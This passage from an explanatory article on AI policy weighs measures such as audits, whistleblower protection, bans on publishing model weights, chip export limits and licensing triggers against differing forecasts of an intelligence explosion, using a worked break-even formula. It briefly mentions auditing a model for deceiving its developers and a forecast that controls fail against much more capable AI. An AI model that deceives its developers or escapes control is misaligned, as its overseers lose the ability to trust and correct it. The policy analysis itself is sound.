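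- Whistleblowers and outside researchers should have better legal protection.
- Governments should employ people who can follow the technology.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers.
- Governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

Most of these measures are useful even if no intelligence explosion comes. An auditor checking whether a model deceives its developers may also find faults that would affect a bank or hospital using it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data to hold back AI that improves itself, but they lose little if a government checks whether it does.

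The group's policies have held up better than its predictions. All the authors thought that AI that could do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Eli Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion. The earlier date is no reason for him to withdraw his support for audits or whistleblowers, because that support never depended on a late date.

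Agreement has not yet led to much action. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see the federal government take concrete steps even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, which both sides support.

### Where the date still decides

One can work out roughly which measures depend on the date. Suppose that a measure costs C, and is worth E if an explosion comes early and L if it comes late. If E and L are both greater than C, the measure is worth taking at any probability. If only E is greater, it is worth taking when

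p > (C − L)/(E − L).

In another invented example, screening orders for synthetic DNA costs 10 and is worth 40 if the explosion comes early and 15 if it comes late, so it is worth doing in either case. A ban on publishing the weights of advanced models costs 30 and is worth 80 if the explosion comes early but only 5 if it comes late. The ban is worth its cost only if the chance of early arrival is above one in three, so the official who puts that chance at 25% should oppose it and the colleague who puts it at 65% should support it.

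Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say the ban does harm if the explosion comes late. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, attackers could exploit a single flaw everywhere, as they did when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. If the ban is worth −15 when the explosion comes late, the break-even chance rises to about 47%. The two sides can therefore disagree about a ban because they expect different dates, different effects from the ban, or both.

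The date also matters for licenses to train the largest models, the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei and others called for in 2026, and restrictions on chip exports. Toner thinks export restrictions can't stop someone from running a dangerous model on eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. That limit is much more useful to someone who expects such a cluster to produce a superintelligence within a few years.

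Both sides support research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls can manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail once AI is much more capable than people. Both sides could support a modest research budget, but only those who expect such AI soon have a strong reason to move thousands of scientists from other work to alignment.

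The two sides said in Asterisk that they were working on measurements to show which future is approaching. A legislature could use one of these as a trigger by passing a law now that requires licenses for large training runs only if AI research speeds up beyond an agreed level. Skeptics could vote for the law because they would expect it never to apply. Believers would want to open the licensing office at once, because they would worry that an intelligence explosion might be over in the year it would take to hire and train staff. Skeptics might agree to this too, since an idle office costs much less than an unneeded licensing system.
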